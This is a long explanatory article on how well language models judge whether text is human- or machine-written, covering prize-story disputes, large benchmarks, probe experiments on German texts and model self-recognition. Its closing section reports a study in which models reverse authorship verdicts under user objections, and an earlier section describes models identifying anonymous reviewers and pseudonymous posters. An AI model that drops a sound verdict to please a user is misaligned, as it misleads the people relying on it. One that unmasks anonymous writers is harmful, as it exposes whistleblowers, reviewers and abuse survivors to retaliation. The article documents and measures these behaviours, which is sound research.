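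The published text may also differ from what the author submitted. John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, another 2026 regional winner whose story detectors flagged, told WhosWho.mt that his accusers had tested the edited version (*Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*, 2026). Editors had corrected, restructured and added to the manuscript, and he said a detector had flagged some of this later material as AI-generated. If so, detectors could flag an author's story for sentences that somebody else wrote.

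### Style against the record of composition

"The issue is not what a detector thinks," DeMicoli said. "The issue is what the evidence shows." A detector's score is evidence too, but he is right that drafts bear more directly on the accusation, because a record of composition can show where a sentence came from, while style shows only that a text resembles machine output. Some of DeMicoli's sentences go back, at times word for word, to pieces he had published since 2010. No language model of that time could have written them, so for those passages the record is close to conclusive, whatever the detector's score.

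Most records are less conclusive than that. A set of dated drafts should count for more the harder it is to fake. Suppose one prize story in 20 is machine-written, and a detector flags 95% of machine stories and 1% of human ones. A flag then raises the odds of machine authorship from 1:19 to 5:1. Suppose also that 60% of honest authors could produce a convincing set of drafts, but only 3% of dishonest ones could. The drafts are then 20 times as probable if the author is honest, and the odds fall to 1:4. But if 20% of dishonest authors could produce such a set, the drafts are only three times as probable, and the odds are still 5:3 in favour of machine authorship.

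These figures are invented and describe neither Nazir nor Kundizeza. Nobody has measured how often a review of drafts wrongly clears or condemns a writer, so such reviews, like Claude's verdict, have no tested error rate. If the figure of 27 hours comes from Word's own counter, it measures how long the files were open, regardless of who or what wrote the sentences.

The content of the drafts matters more than the hours spent on them, and an interviewer can ask the author why they cut a particular scene. Records that other people hold are harder to fake than an author's own files, and in Kundizeza's case the publisher also supplied documents showing how the story developed.

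Unlike their critics, the two prize bodies saw this material, which is a strong reason to give their findings more weight than a score. Neither body was a neutral judge, since withdrawing the award would have embarrassed its own panel. The Caine Prize partly dealt with this by bringing in an outside investigator. But neither published the drafts, and its announcement gave sceptics little to examine. In July a commentator for UnHerd (2026) still called at least three of the Commonwealth stories "most likely generated by AI". Kundizeza told NPR that some people still hold on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who argues with it comes across as "anti-tech".

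## The 2026 test of 72 language models as judges of authorship

After testing 72 language models, Desai and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early" when it asked Claude about its prize story. Their results support this conclusion for the strongest models and ordinary English prose. The results are weaker for smaller models, human writing that a chatbot has reworked, and other languages.

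### Four kinds of text

Each model got one document and one prompt, with no web access, tools or examples. It had to judge the ideas and the prose separately, quote evidence, and estimate the machine's share of each from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counted as a verdict of AI.

The researchers gave 860 documents to 72 models that 13 companies released between July 2024 and November 2026. People had thought up and written 229 of the documents, and models had thought up and written 287. In 294, a model had written up or reworked a person's ideas, and in 50, a person had written up a model's ideas. Ten of the models also judged more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections of essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other writing. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the 860 documents, was too expensive to run on the larger set.

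The headline scores average the four kinds of text equally, so the 50 documents in the smallest group account for a quarter of every score. These documents are the stories that Rajendhran's 17 computer scientists wrote from machine outlines. Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 9.6 points at judging ideas, and 8.5 of those points come from 17 of these stories. The scores for prose depend much less on this group.

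### From guessing to 91%

GPT-4o, from August 2024, got both labels right 27% of the time. A program that called every text human would have scored 25%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 59%. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had the highest score, 91%, and the other leading models of that autumn scored between 74% and 89%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%.

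Models that do well on general benchmarks also did well here, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation doesn't show why newer models do better, because they are more capable and have also seen far more machine-written text in training. A June 2026 experiment by n8programs helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-4, told to answer in one word, classified 52 of 100 passages correctly, about as many as by guessing. When the prompt also included four human and four machine passages with the right labels, it classified 85% correctly. An old model could therefore do much of the task once it had examples, and n8programs concludes that it had lacked exposure to machine prose.

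The examples may also have corrected a bad threshold for labeling text machine-written. In the 2023 test on TuringBench, GPT-4 labeled nearly every text machine-written, and a model that does this could become much more accurate just by labeling more texts human. Overall accuracy can't show which of these happened.

n8programs then built a harder test from 1,526 passages, half of them human, each of which had fooled another model twice. GPT-5.5 got 87% right without examples and 96% with eight of each kind, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 73% to 94%. The best set-up still flagged 4.6% of the human passages, which n8programs considers too many even for casual use. That rate is probably much higher than it would be on ordinary writing, since the test left out everything easy. Pangram had a hand in this experiment too: it paid for the computing, its chief executive suggested the idea, and the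 passages came from its dataset.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had also published an evaluation in September. It used private writing samples, which are useful because they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. According to Desai and colleagues, the evaluation found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors. Desai and colleagues used mostly public collections, but they also tested two models on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

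### One false flag in 9,687

The researchers counted false positives on 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten, or 0.1%.

One error in 9,687 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.05%. Even at that rate, with Carbon catching 97% of fully machine-written texts, about 95% of its flags would be correct in a class where one essay in a hundred is machine-written. No assistant in the 2023 tests was nearly this accurate.

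The trusted set leaves out 2,002 other documents labelled human. These include everything not in English, because some of it may have been machine-translated, and some contaminated web pages, such as old snippets with AI-written summaries attached. The models flagged these documents more often. The published rates imply that Sol flagged about 5% of them, Opus 5.5 between 3% and 4%, and Carbon just under 2%. Some of those flags were probably correct, but someone who pastes in an essay in Polish or Hindi still can't rely on the 0.01% figure.

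The models also flagged more text when it was new. Desai and colleagues took 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram labelled 812 human and 188 machine-written. The leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the 812 labelled human, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, flagged 21%. If Pangram was right about every article, the model with the 5% rate flagged about 41 articles wrongly and 188 correctly, and more than half of the articles DeepSeek flagged were written by people.

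Pangram may not have been right about every article, and nobody knows who wrote them. Using one detector to grade another only measures how much they agree. It is also awkward that one researcher, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram, which gave the project free use of its detector. Another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. But the main result hardly helps Pangram, because general assistants did about as well as its product, and Sol did so for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at list prices.

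### Reworked texts and smaller models

The table gives the share of documents in the large collection whose prose each system judged correctly. The human column includes the documents the researchers later distrusted.

| | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
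| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2% | 90.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.8% | 91.1% | 68.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 95.8% | 56.0% | 25.8% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored |

Even the best models missed nearly a fifth of the human texts that a machine had reworked. They did slightly worse on the small sample, with Fable 5.2 catching 81% and Opus 5.5 catching 77.5%. So a verdict of "human" from one of these models is good evidence that a chatbot didn't write the text from scratch, but much weaker evidence that the writer had no help from one.

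Some of those misses should not count against the models, because the benchmarks count a text as AI prose however lightly a machine edited it. If a machine supplied 2% of the wording and a model correctly estimated the share at 0.02, the benchmarks would score that answer as wrong.

The smaller models make a different and more harmful mistake, which is to call human writing machine-written. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this with 18% of the human documents, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 5, meaning it is about five times as likely to flag a machine-written document as a human one. In a class where one essay in ten is machine-written, nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. ChatGPT's ratio in Caiado and Hahsler's 2023 test was 3.75. A user who knows only that AI can now detect AI may be asking a model that is hardly better at it than the one Jared Mumm used.

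A model's error rate can vary a lot between tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly judged 97% of the human documents in the large collection to be human-written, but only 86% in the small sample, where it wrongly flagged about 33 of 229. Different versions of the model may account for part of the gap, since the September version did better on the small sample than the October one.

### The bare question

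Few people write prompts as careful as the researchers'. Desai and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by giving Sol about 5,500 documents with four prompts, starting with a bare question and adding more structure each time.

The wording of the question made little difference for prose. Accuracy rose from 88% to 90%, and the false-positive rate stayed just above 3%. That rate is far above Sol's 0.1% on the trusted documents, so this set probably contained more doubtful text. Wording mattered more for ideas. With the bare question, Sol wrongly attributed human ideas to a machine 23% of the time. Adding definitions of "ideas" and "prose" cut this to 11%, requiring structured reasoning cut it to 3%, and asking about ideas and prose together cut it to 2%.

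The bare question gave especially poor results for writers who had used a chatbot to word their own ideas. Sol credited them with those ideas only 64% of the time, compared with 97% with the full prompt. Presumably it inferred from the machine's wording that the ideas were the machine's too, a mistake that the definitions include a warning against.

### Dates and other stated reasons

The models gave reasons for each verdict, so the researchers could check whether those reasons were sound. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models. A date is poor evidence of who wrote the final wording, because a chatbot can polish a 2015 abstract without changing the year. When Opus used this argument on texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared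 with 80% for that kind of text overall.

Opus probably reached its verdict on other grounds and added the date as a supporting argument. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed for Opus, Sol or Carbon, no more than when they reran the same prompt. DeepSeek's verdicts did depend on dates. With the years changed, it switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI and only one to human.

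Explanations from different models largely agreed. Opus and Sol reached the same verdict on prose for 97% of the documents they both explained, and mostly cited the same evidence. They agreed less about which piece of evidence had decided the verdict, so that part of an explanation deserves particular scepticism. Both treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose, stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual detail as a sign of a human. Earlier research on machine writing had found the same cues. The models' agreement doesn't prove the cues reliable, since models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

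### Which machine?

People still ask assistants whether a particular model wrote a text, as Mumm did. Desai and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the source of 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models. Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other companies. It named the exact model for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

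A high detection rate is again misleading without the false positives. Fable recognised 99% of Claude's texts as Anthropic's, but it also attributed many rival companies' texts to Anthropic, so its "Anthropic" answers were right only 51% of the time. Nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were attributed to Claude. The researchers suspect distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output and picks up its style. The 51% would be higher if more of the texts were Claude's, but identifying Claude as the writer is clearly much less reliable than identifying a text as machine-written.

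### Which person?

The researchers then changed a few words of the prompt to ask which person had written a text. Their main test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference's review process, did this part alone, with approval from his university's ethics board.

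Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of the reviews without a list of candidates. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer of 49%, and DeepSeek of 5%.

Reviewers at such a conference have usually published a lot, which makes them easier to recognise than most people. On Reddit, Fable identified the username behind 31% of recent comments. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2% for people with none. In fiction, it identified every author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those with no profile there.

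When a model rates from 0 to 3 how well it knows a name, the rating predicts quite well whether it can recognise that person's writing. Among the ICML reviewers, Fable identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

Part of this is knowing who works on what. In a test on 34 research papers, Opus could name one of the authors from five keywords for 12% of papers, from the title and abstract for 53%, and from the full text for 76%. The improvement with the full text suggests that the writing itself helps identify an author, though a full paper also contains more technical detail than an abstract. Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own work. Fable named 80% of the public reviewers who did so and 17% of those who didn't.

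Repeating the question is more useful here than it was for Mumm. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable gave the same name every time for about a third of the comments, and about three quarters of those names were right. With so many possible names, wrong guesses tend to differ from run to run.

### Stated confidence and refusals

Fable's stated confidence in its guesses was too low. On the public texts, it averaged 17%, but 27% of the guesses were right. Among guesses with a stated confidence of 25% or more, 87% were right. A user can therefore ignore the low-confidence guesses and rely on the rest, which makes the threat to anonymity worse than the overall accuracy suggests.

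DeepSeek stated the highest average confidence of the five models and was the least accurate. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable. The same stated confidence can therefore be too low for one assistant and close to meaningless for another.

The models rarely refused to name an author. Fable and Opus refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of documents. They sometimes answered that the author was anonymous, mostly because they found too little evidence. Including those answers, Fable gave no name for 6.9% of documents. It mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person in only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers.

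Refusals also depended on how the researchers reached the model. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments. Through the ordinary programming interface, it gave none for 14. The model is the same, so developers evidently have some room to change this behaviour. (On the question of human or machine, Fable refused only two of the 860 documents.)

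### How a question about a machine can expose a person

Academics have reason to ask whether a machine wrote an anonymous text. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews in the study machine-written, so a researcher who receives a harsh, vague review may well paste it into an assistant, hoping to hear that a chatbot wrote it. If the assistant answers that a person wrote it, the researcher is likely to ask who. The text is already in the conversation, and in the study the second question needed only a slightly different prompt.

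Answering whether a person wrote a review can identify the reviewer even if nobody asks who it was, because the evidence that a text is human often also points to a particular person. In one of the study's examples, a model judged that a story was human-written because of its unidiomatic English. In another, it identified a reviewer partly by "faintly non-native syntax", along with British spelling and a specialist's view of one economic puzzle. An assistant that explains in detail why a review sounds human may describe its author closely enough for a colleague to recognise them.

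The result may be retaliation against a reviewer, or harassment of someone who posts under a pseudonym. Desai and colleagues are most worried about whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. Naming the wrong person can be just as harmful, because that person can't use drafts to show that they didn't write the text. Philosophers heard about the finding almost at once. In *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, Weinberg (2026) mentions a tip about the subject from an anonymous reader.

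People who write their own prose are the easiest for the models to identify. For public reviews that Pangram had labelled machine-written, the models named the human author only 1% to 4% of the time. Rewording a text with a chatbot also makes its author somewhat harder to identify. After Gemini rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise who wrote them, the share whose authors Opus and Gemini could identify fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus's share fell only from 35% to 31%. But the same models usually recognise a reworded text as AI prose, so a reviewer who uses a chatbot to stay anonymous risks being accused of letting it write the review.

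## Why a model can register authorship and still answer wrongly: an experiment with German texts

Two of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, failed badly on a smaller test in German. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had them write short messages for a private group chat, then asked them and two other commercial models whether a person or an AI had written each one. With each of the five prompts he tried, no model identified more than 16% of the machine-written messages as AI. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own, and Opus at most 14%.

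Opus's confidence ratings were much better than its verdicts. Depending on the prompt, it rated a random machine message as more AI-like than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time. Its main fault was therefore that its threshold for calling a message machine-written was too high, so it called nearly everything human. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked such pairs correctly only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing and can't be fixed by changing the threshold.

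Outsiders can't inspect the internals of commercial models, so Laubrock ran his main experiment on six small open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They were two sizes of Gemma 3, plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. He tested each as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, and again after *post-training*, the stages that turn it into an assistant.

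### Three collections of German texts

The first collection had chat messages by students in a psychology course, with counterparts by GPT-5.4 and Opus. Some prompts included the student's other messages as a style guide, and the models then revised those imitations after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words, which left 61 human and 239 machine messages. The second collection had 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles, some by a local journalist and the rest by GPT-5.4 working from the same facts. The third had 119 summaries of textbook chapters, each paired with one by ChatGPT.

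Laubrock published the code and the derived results, but he can't share any of these collections. The students have not yet consented to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The chat messages are useful because nobody had published them, so no model could have memorised them, but other researchers can't rerun the authorship tests on the same texts. Laubrock is also the study's only author. AI agents helped him run the analyses, and Claude reviewed drafts in the role of a referee.

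### Linear probes and sensitivity

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list at the end of the prompt determines the next word, which here is the answer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read some property, such as authorship, from that list. If the numbers are h₁ to hₙ, it calculates

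$$\text{score}=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\cdots+w_nh_n+b$$

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to separate labelled examples as well as possible, then tests the probe on new texts. Laubrock always held out a human text together with the machine texts based on it, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. When he shuffled the labels, the probes' performance fell to chance.

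He also asked each model in German for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). He used the probabilities the model gave the two words, rather than the answer itself, to calculate the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of P(KI)/P(Mensch). This gives every text a graded score, even if the model would answer "Mensch" every time.

*Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d prime", measures how well such scores separate human from machine texts. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, d' is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Laubrock calculated it from AUROC, the ranking measure in Sadasivan and colleagues' proof:

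$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUROC})$$

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d' of 0 is chance, or an AUROC of 50%. A d' of 1 corresponds to 76%, and a d' of −1 to 24%, which means the judge usually scores human texts as more AI-like than machine texts. Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so a general bias against answering "AI" can't lower d'.

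### Good probes, poor answers

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance. Each cell below gives the d' of the answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt.

| | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
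| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

In 23 of the 36 conditions in the table, the model preferred the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of the chats as AI when the prompt named the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

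A classifier that looked only at word frequencies did at least as well as the typical probe, so the information was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. In a separate experiment, people ranked the chat messages about as well as the probes did. A probe also shows only that information is available, and the model may never use it. It would therefore be too strong to say that the models knew who wrote the texts and said something else.

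Several models relied on the wrong features. After post-training, most of them treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI in the chats, even though the human messages had more long words and adjectives. Laubrock suggests that the models used an outdated picture of AI prose as formal and impersonal, though he couldn't test this. GPT-5.4 doesn't write that way when asked to sound like a friend in a group chat.

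The features that distinguish machine-written from human-written text also depend on the kind of text. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order. A model can therefore score below chance on chat messages by applying a rule that works for news, without reversing its judgment.

Labelled examples helped somewhat. With 16 of them in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Two examples made hardly any difference. Even with 16, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 remained below chance on the chats.

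The same gap between probes and answers appears in other tasks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify queries by the capabilities they require, with three labels per query. For 30% of the queries, a probe got all three labels right and the model's answer did not. The reverse happened for only 4%.

### What post-training changed

Post-training lowered the d' of the answers in 14 of the 18 comparisons in the table, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would lower the AUROC of a judge at chance from 50% to about 40%.

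The average is more trustworthy than the result for any one model on any one collection. Laubrock repeated the comparisons with two other prompts and found a mean drop of 0.29 across all three, but only 8 of the 18 model-collection pairs got worse with every prompt. When the question came before the text, the average drop was no longer statistically significant. The newspaper results are also based on only 14 articles.

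Some developers had released a version of their model from each stage of post-training. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, d' on the textbook summaries fell during *supervised fine-tuning*, an early stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, and hardly changed after that.

To find out where in the prompt the difference arose, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and of Apertus, halfway up the network. Copying the states for the question and the answer cue that followed it carried over the whole difference, while copying those for the text changed almost nothing. When the fine-tuned Apertus was given the base model's states for the question and answer cue, its d' rose from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. At that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text when processing the question, but had changed its representation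 of the text little. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, the states for the text also mattered.

Post-training can also improve a model's judgments. Laubrock gave the models true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in every base model, but the base version of Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a d' of −0.88. After fine-tuning, Apertus ranked them perfectly, and OLMo 2's d' rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The statements are public, so other researchers can check this part of the study.

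The fine-tuning data may explain this. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2 and a sample of those used for Apertus. He found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training may improve the kinds of judgment it includes examples of and accidentally disrupt others, but a keyword search of two datasets can't establish that.

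### Telling a model how common AI texts are

Laubrock also tested whether the models used a stated base rate sensibly. He added a sentence saying that AI had written 20% of the texts in the study, or 80%, and compared the answers. By Bayes' rule, only the prior odds should change, from 1:4 to 4:1, because the text and its likelihood ratio stay the same. The odds of "AI" should therefore become 16 times as high for every text, and the log-odds should rise by

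$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\ln 16\approx 2.77$$

The base models moved too little, by between 0.18 and 1.40. After post-training, five of the six moved too much, by between 3.67 and 10.93. The largest shift multiplied the odds by about 56,000 instead of 16. The sixth, OLMo 3, moved by 1.21.

Some of this overreaction occurred because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The wording also mattered, since Gemma 3 4B's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the same information but named the human share first. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats such a sentence as a hint about the expected answer.

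If so, when a teacher mentions that most of the class probably used AI, the model could repeat that suspicion as its own verdict. The risk is greatest when the model is poor at judging the text itself, because it then has little besides the teacher's remark to base an answer on.

Other research has found the opposite mistake. *CogBias* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and another in which language models neglected them less when the prompt gave counts, such as 10 essays in 1,000. *BASIL* (2025) cites work in which models departed further from Bayes' rule than people did when updating their beliefs. A user therefore can't assume that an assistant has given a stated base rate the right weight, or guess whether it has given too much or too little.

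### Adding 2,000 labelled judgments

Laubrock then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 of its original training conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The human-written texts came from the Austrian daily *Der Standard*, and Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote the rest.

The extra judgments came in four versions. One had correct authorship labels and another had random ones. A third followed a stereotype, with the more formal texts labelled AI regardless of who wrote them. The fourth used the same texts but labelled them by topic (politics, business or society), to check whether practice at any judgment would help. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

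| Extra judgments | New news texts | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Before training, the model was guessing. After training with correct labels, it was good at judging the authorship of news, including newspaper segments by GPT-5.4, which had written none of the training texts. It also became fairly good on textbook summaries. On the chats, it did worse than chance, and reliably worse than after training with random labels or on the topic question.

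To find out why, Laubrock trained a probe for news authorship on the original base model and applied it to the chats, which it ranked in the wrong order. The fine-tuned model's answers followed the probe's scores for individual messages, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had apparently learned what distinguishes AI news from human news and applied it to messages in which the same features indicate the opposite. A developer who tested the model only on news would have seen a huge improvement and missed the harm to its answers about chats.

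The experiment shows that a few labels can set the direction of a model's answers, at least in this model, but it leaves open which part of ordinary post-training makes them worse. The official fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 scores about −0.5 on the newspaper and textbook collections, while Laubrock's version without extra judgments stayed near zero. He had used only about 2% of the official conversations and a lighter training method.

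### Can a model recognise its own writing?

GPT-5.4's failure to spot its own messages is understandable because, like ChatGPT in Mumm's case, it had no record of what it had written. *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore defines self-recognition as noticing the statistical regularities of one's own text, without recalling writing it.

Studies disagree about whether models can recognize their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found models had some ability to tell their own text from text by people or other models, and another that found they simply picked whichever answer they thought best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models rarely claimed any text as their own, and did little better than chance when they had to say which of ten models had written a text.

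In the largest of these tests, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then had every model judge all of them along with 1,000 human texts. Four models were significantly better at recognising their own texts as machine-written than texts by other models from the same period, and three were significantly worse. Asking the suspected model itself, as Mumm did, is therefore not reliably better than asking another model.

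A model can nevertheless react to its own text without reporting that reaction. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next word as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five post-trained models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect did not appear in models with about 2 billion parameters and was largest in those with about 70 billion.

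Post-training seems to create this reaction. The base version of OLMo 3 32B lacked it, and it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that made Laubrock's models worse at judging authorship. At first it appeared only when the text was in the assistant's own turn, and further training extended it to text elsewhere, such as an essay a user pastes in. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a similar result for Llama 3 8B, which recognised its own text after post-training but did poorly before. These findings are compatible with Laubrock's, because recognising one's own style is a different task from judging whether any AI wrote a text.

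### Why frontier models do so much better

Model size can't explain the results of the first German test, because the same models did well elsewhere. On the 860 documents that Desai and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 judged the prose correctly 81% of the time and Opus 4.6 84%. Those documents came from collections that averaged 751 words per text, while the German chat messages were a few short sentences long. The messages were also in another language, and many had been revised to remove signs of AI. Neither study separates the effects of length, language and revision, but any of them could make a verdict of "human" nearly worthless.

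Short texts don't explain why the small models also failed on the textbook summaries, which a count of words could classify almost perfectly. The models' size and age probably matter there. Most of the models Laubrock tested date from 2024 or 2025, and the machine texts came from newer ones. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that age can matter more than size. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, judged the prose correctly 31% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every text human. Qwen3.5 27B, from February 2026, scored 71% even though it is less than half as large.

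Yuan and colleagues found the same improvement over time with texts of typically 150 to 300 words. Average accuracy was 52% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 60.5% for the next group and 93.7% for models from 2026. The middle group wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts, and the newest group 3.6%. Even the lower rate is too high to support accusations. In a class where one essay in ten is machine-written, if the newest models caught about 90% of the machine texts, roughly a quarter of the essays they flagged would be human-written.

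The form of the answer may also matter. Laubrock's models had to answer in one word, and he switched off the written reasoning that some of them would normally produce first. Yuan and colleagues asked for an explanation with each verdict, and Desai and colleagues asked for quoted evidence. A fuller prompt barely improved GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments of prose, but Sol can reason before it answers even a bare question, so that comparison can't show how well it would do if it had to answer at once. Asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since Yuan and colleagues found that different models cited the same clear, orderly structure as evidence for opposite verdicts.

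## How often models reverse their verdict when a user objects

The tests described so far scored a model's first answer. But a user who dislikes a verdict can argue with it, and will probably remember the last answer. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, going along with a user's view more than the evidence justifies. *Jagged Judges*, which Meta researchers released in August 2026, measured how often models abandon a verdict under pressure. One of the tasks was distinguishing human-written from machine-written text.

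### Ten rounds of objections

The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. The models answered seven questions, mostly about whether a text was unsafe or toxic, or whether a chatbot had dodged a political request. They answered each question on a two-way scale and on a five-point scale, for 14 tasks in total. The authorship question used 100 texts from MAGE, a public collection of human and machine writing from 2024.

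After the first verdict, a simulated user objected for up to ten turns, always arguing for the opposite verdict, whether or not the first one was right. There were six kinds of pressure:

1. Mild doubt: the user asks whether the model is sure and tells it to reconsider.
2. Counterargument: the user asserts the opposite verdict and argues for it.
3. Expert authority: the user attributes the opposite verdict to an expert with 15 years of experience.
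4. Claimed consensus: the user says that three independent reviewers all reached the opposite verdict, and gives an argument from each.
5. Mixture: the user goes through the first four in random order.
6. Adaptive persuader: another model reads the conversation and writes each new objection to attack the latest reply.

With the first four, the user only repeated the same objection. The expert and the reviewers were fictitious, and language models wrote their arguments.

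On the two-way scale, any change of verdict counted as a reversal. On the five-point scale, the verdict had to move at least two places, so a move from 4 ("likely AI-generated") to 2 ("likely human-written") counted, but a move from 4 to 3 did not. This rule also seems to count a move from 5 to 3 as a reversal, though 3 means "uncertain" on the authorship scale and the change might be an improvement.

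### Authorship verdicts were the least stable

The table gives the share of authorship verdicts that the models had reversed by the end, averaged over all nine.

| Pressure | Two-way scale | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 41% | 45% |
| Counterargument | 44% | 35% |
| Expert authority | 41% | 47% |
| Claimed consensus | 71% | 66% |
| Mixture | 64% | 58% |
| Adaptive persuader | 77% | 91% |

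Authorship had the highest reversal rate of the seven questions in every row on both scales, except that on the two-way scale the adaptive persuader reversed slightly more verdicts in one of the safety tasks (79%) than on authorship.

Random variation explains few of these reversals. When the researchers asked the models the same authorship question again without objecting, only 7% of the two-way verdicts and 3% of the five-point verdicts changed.

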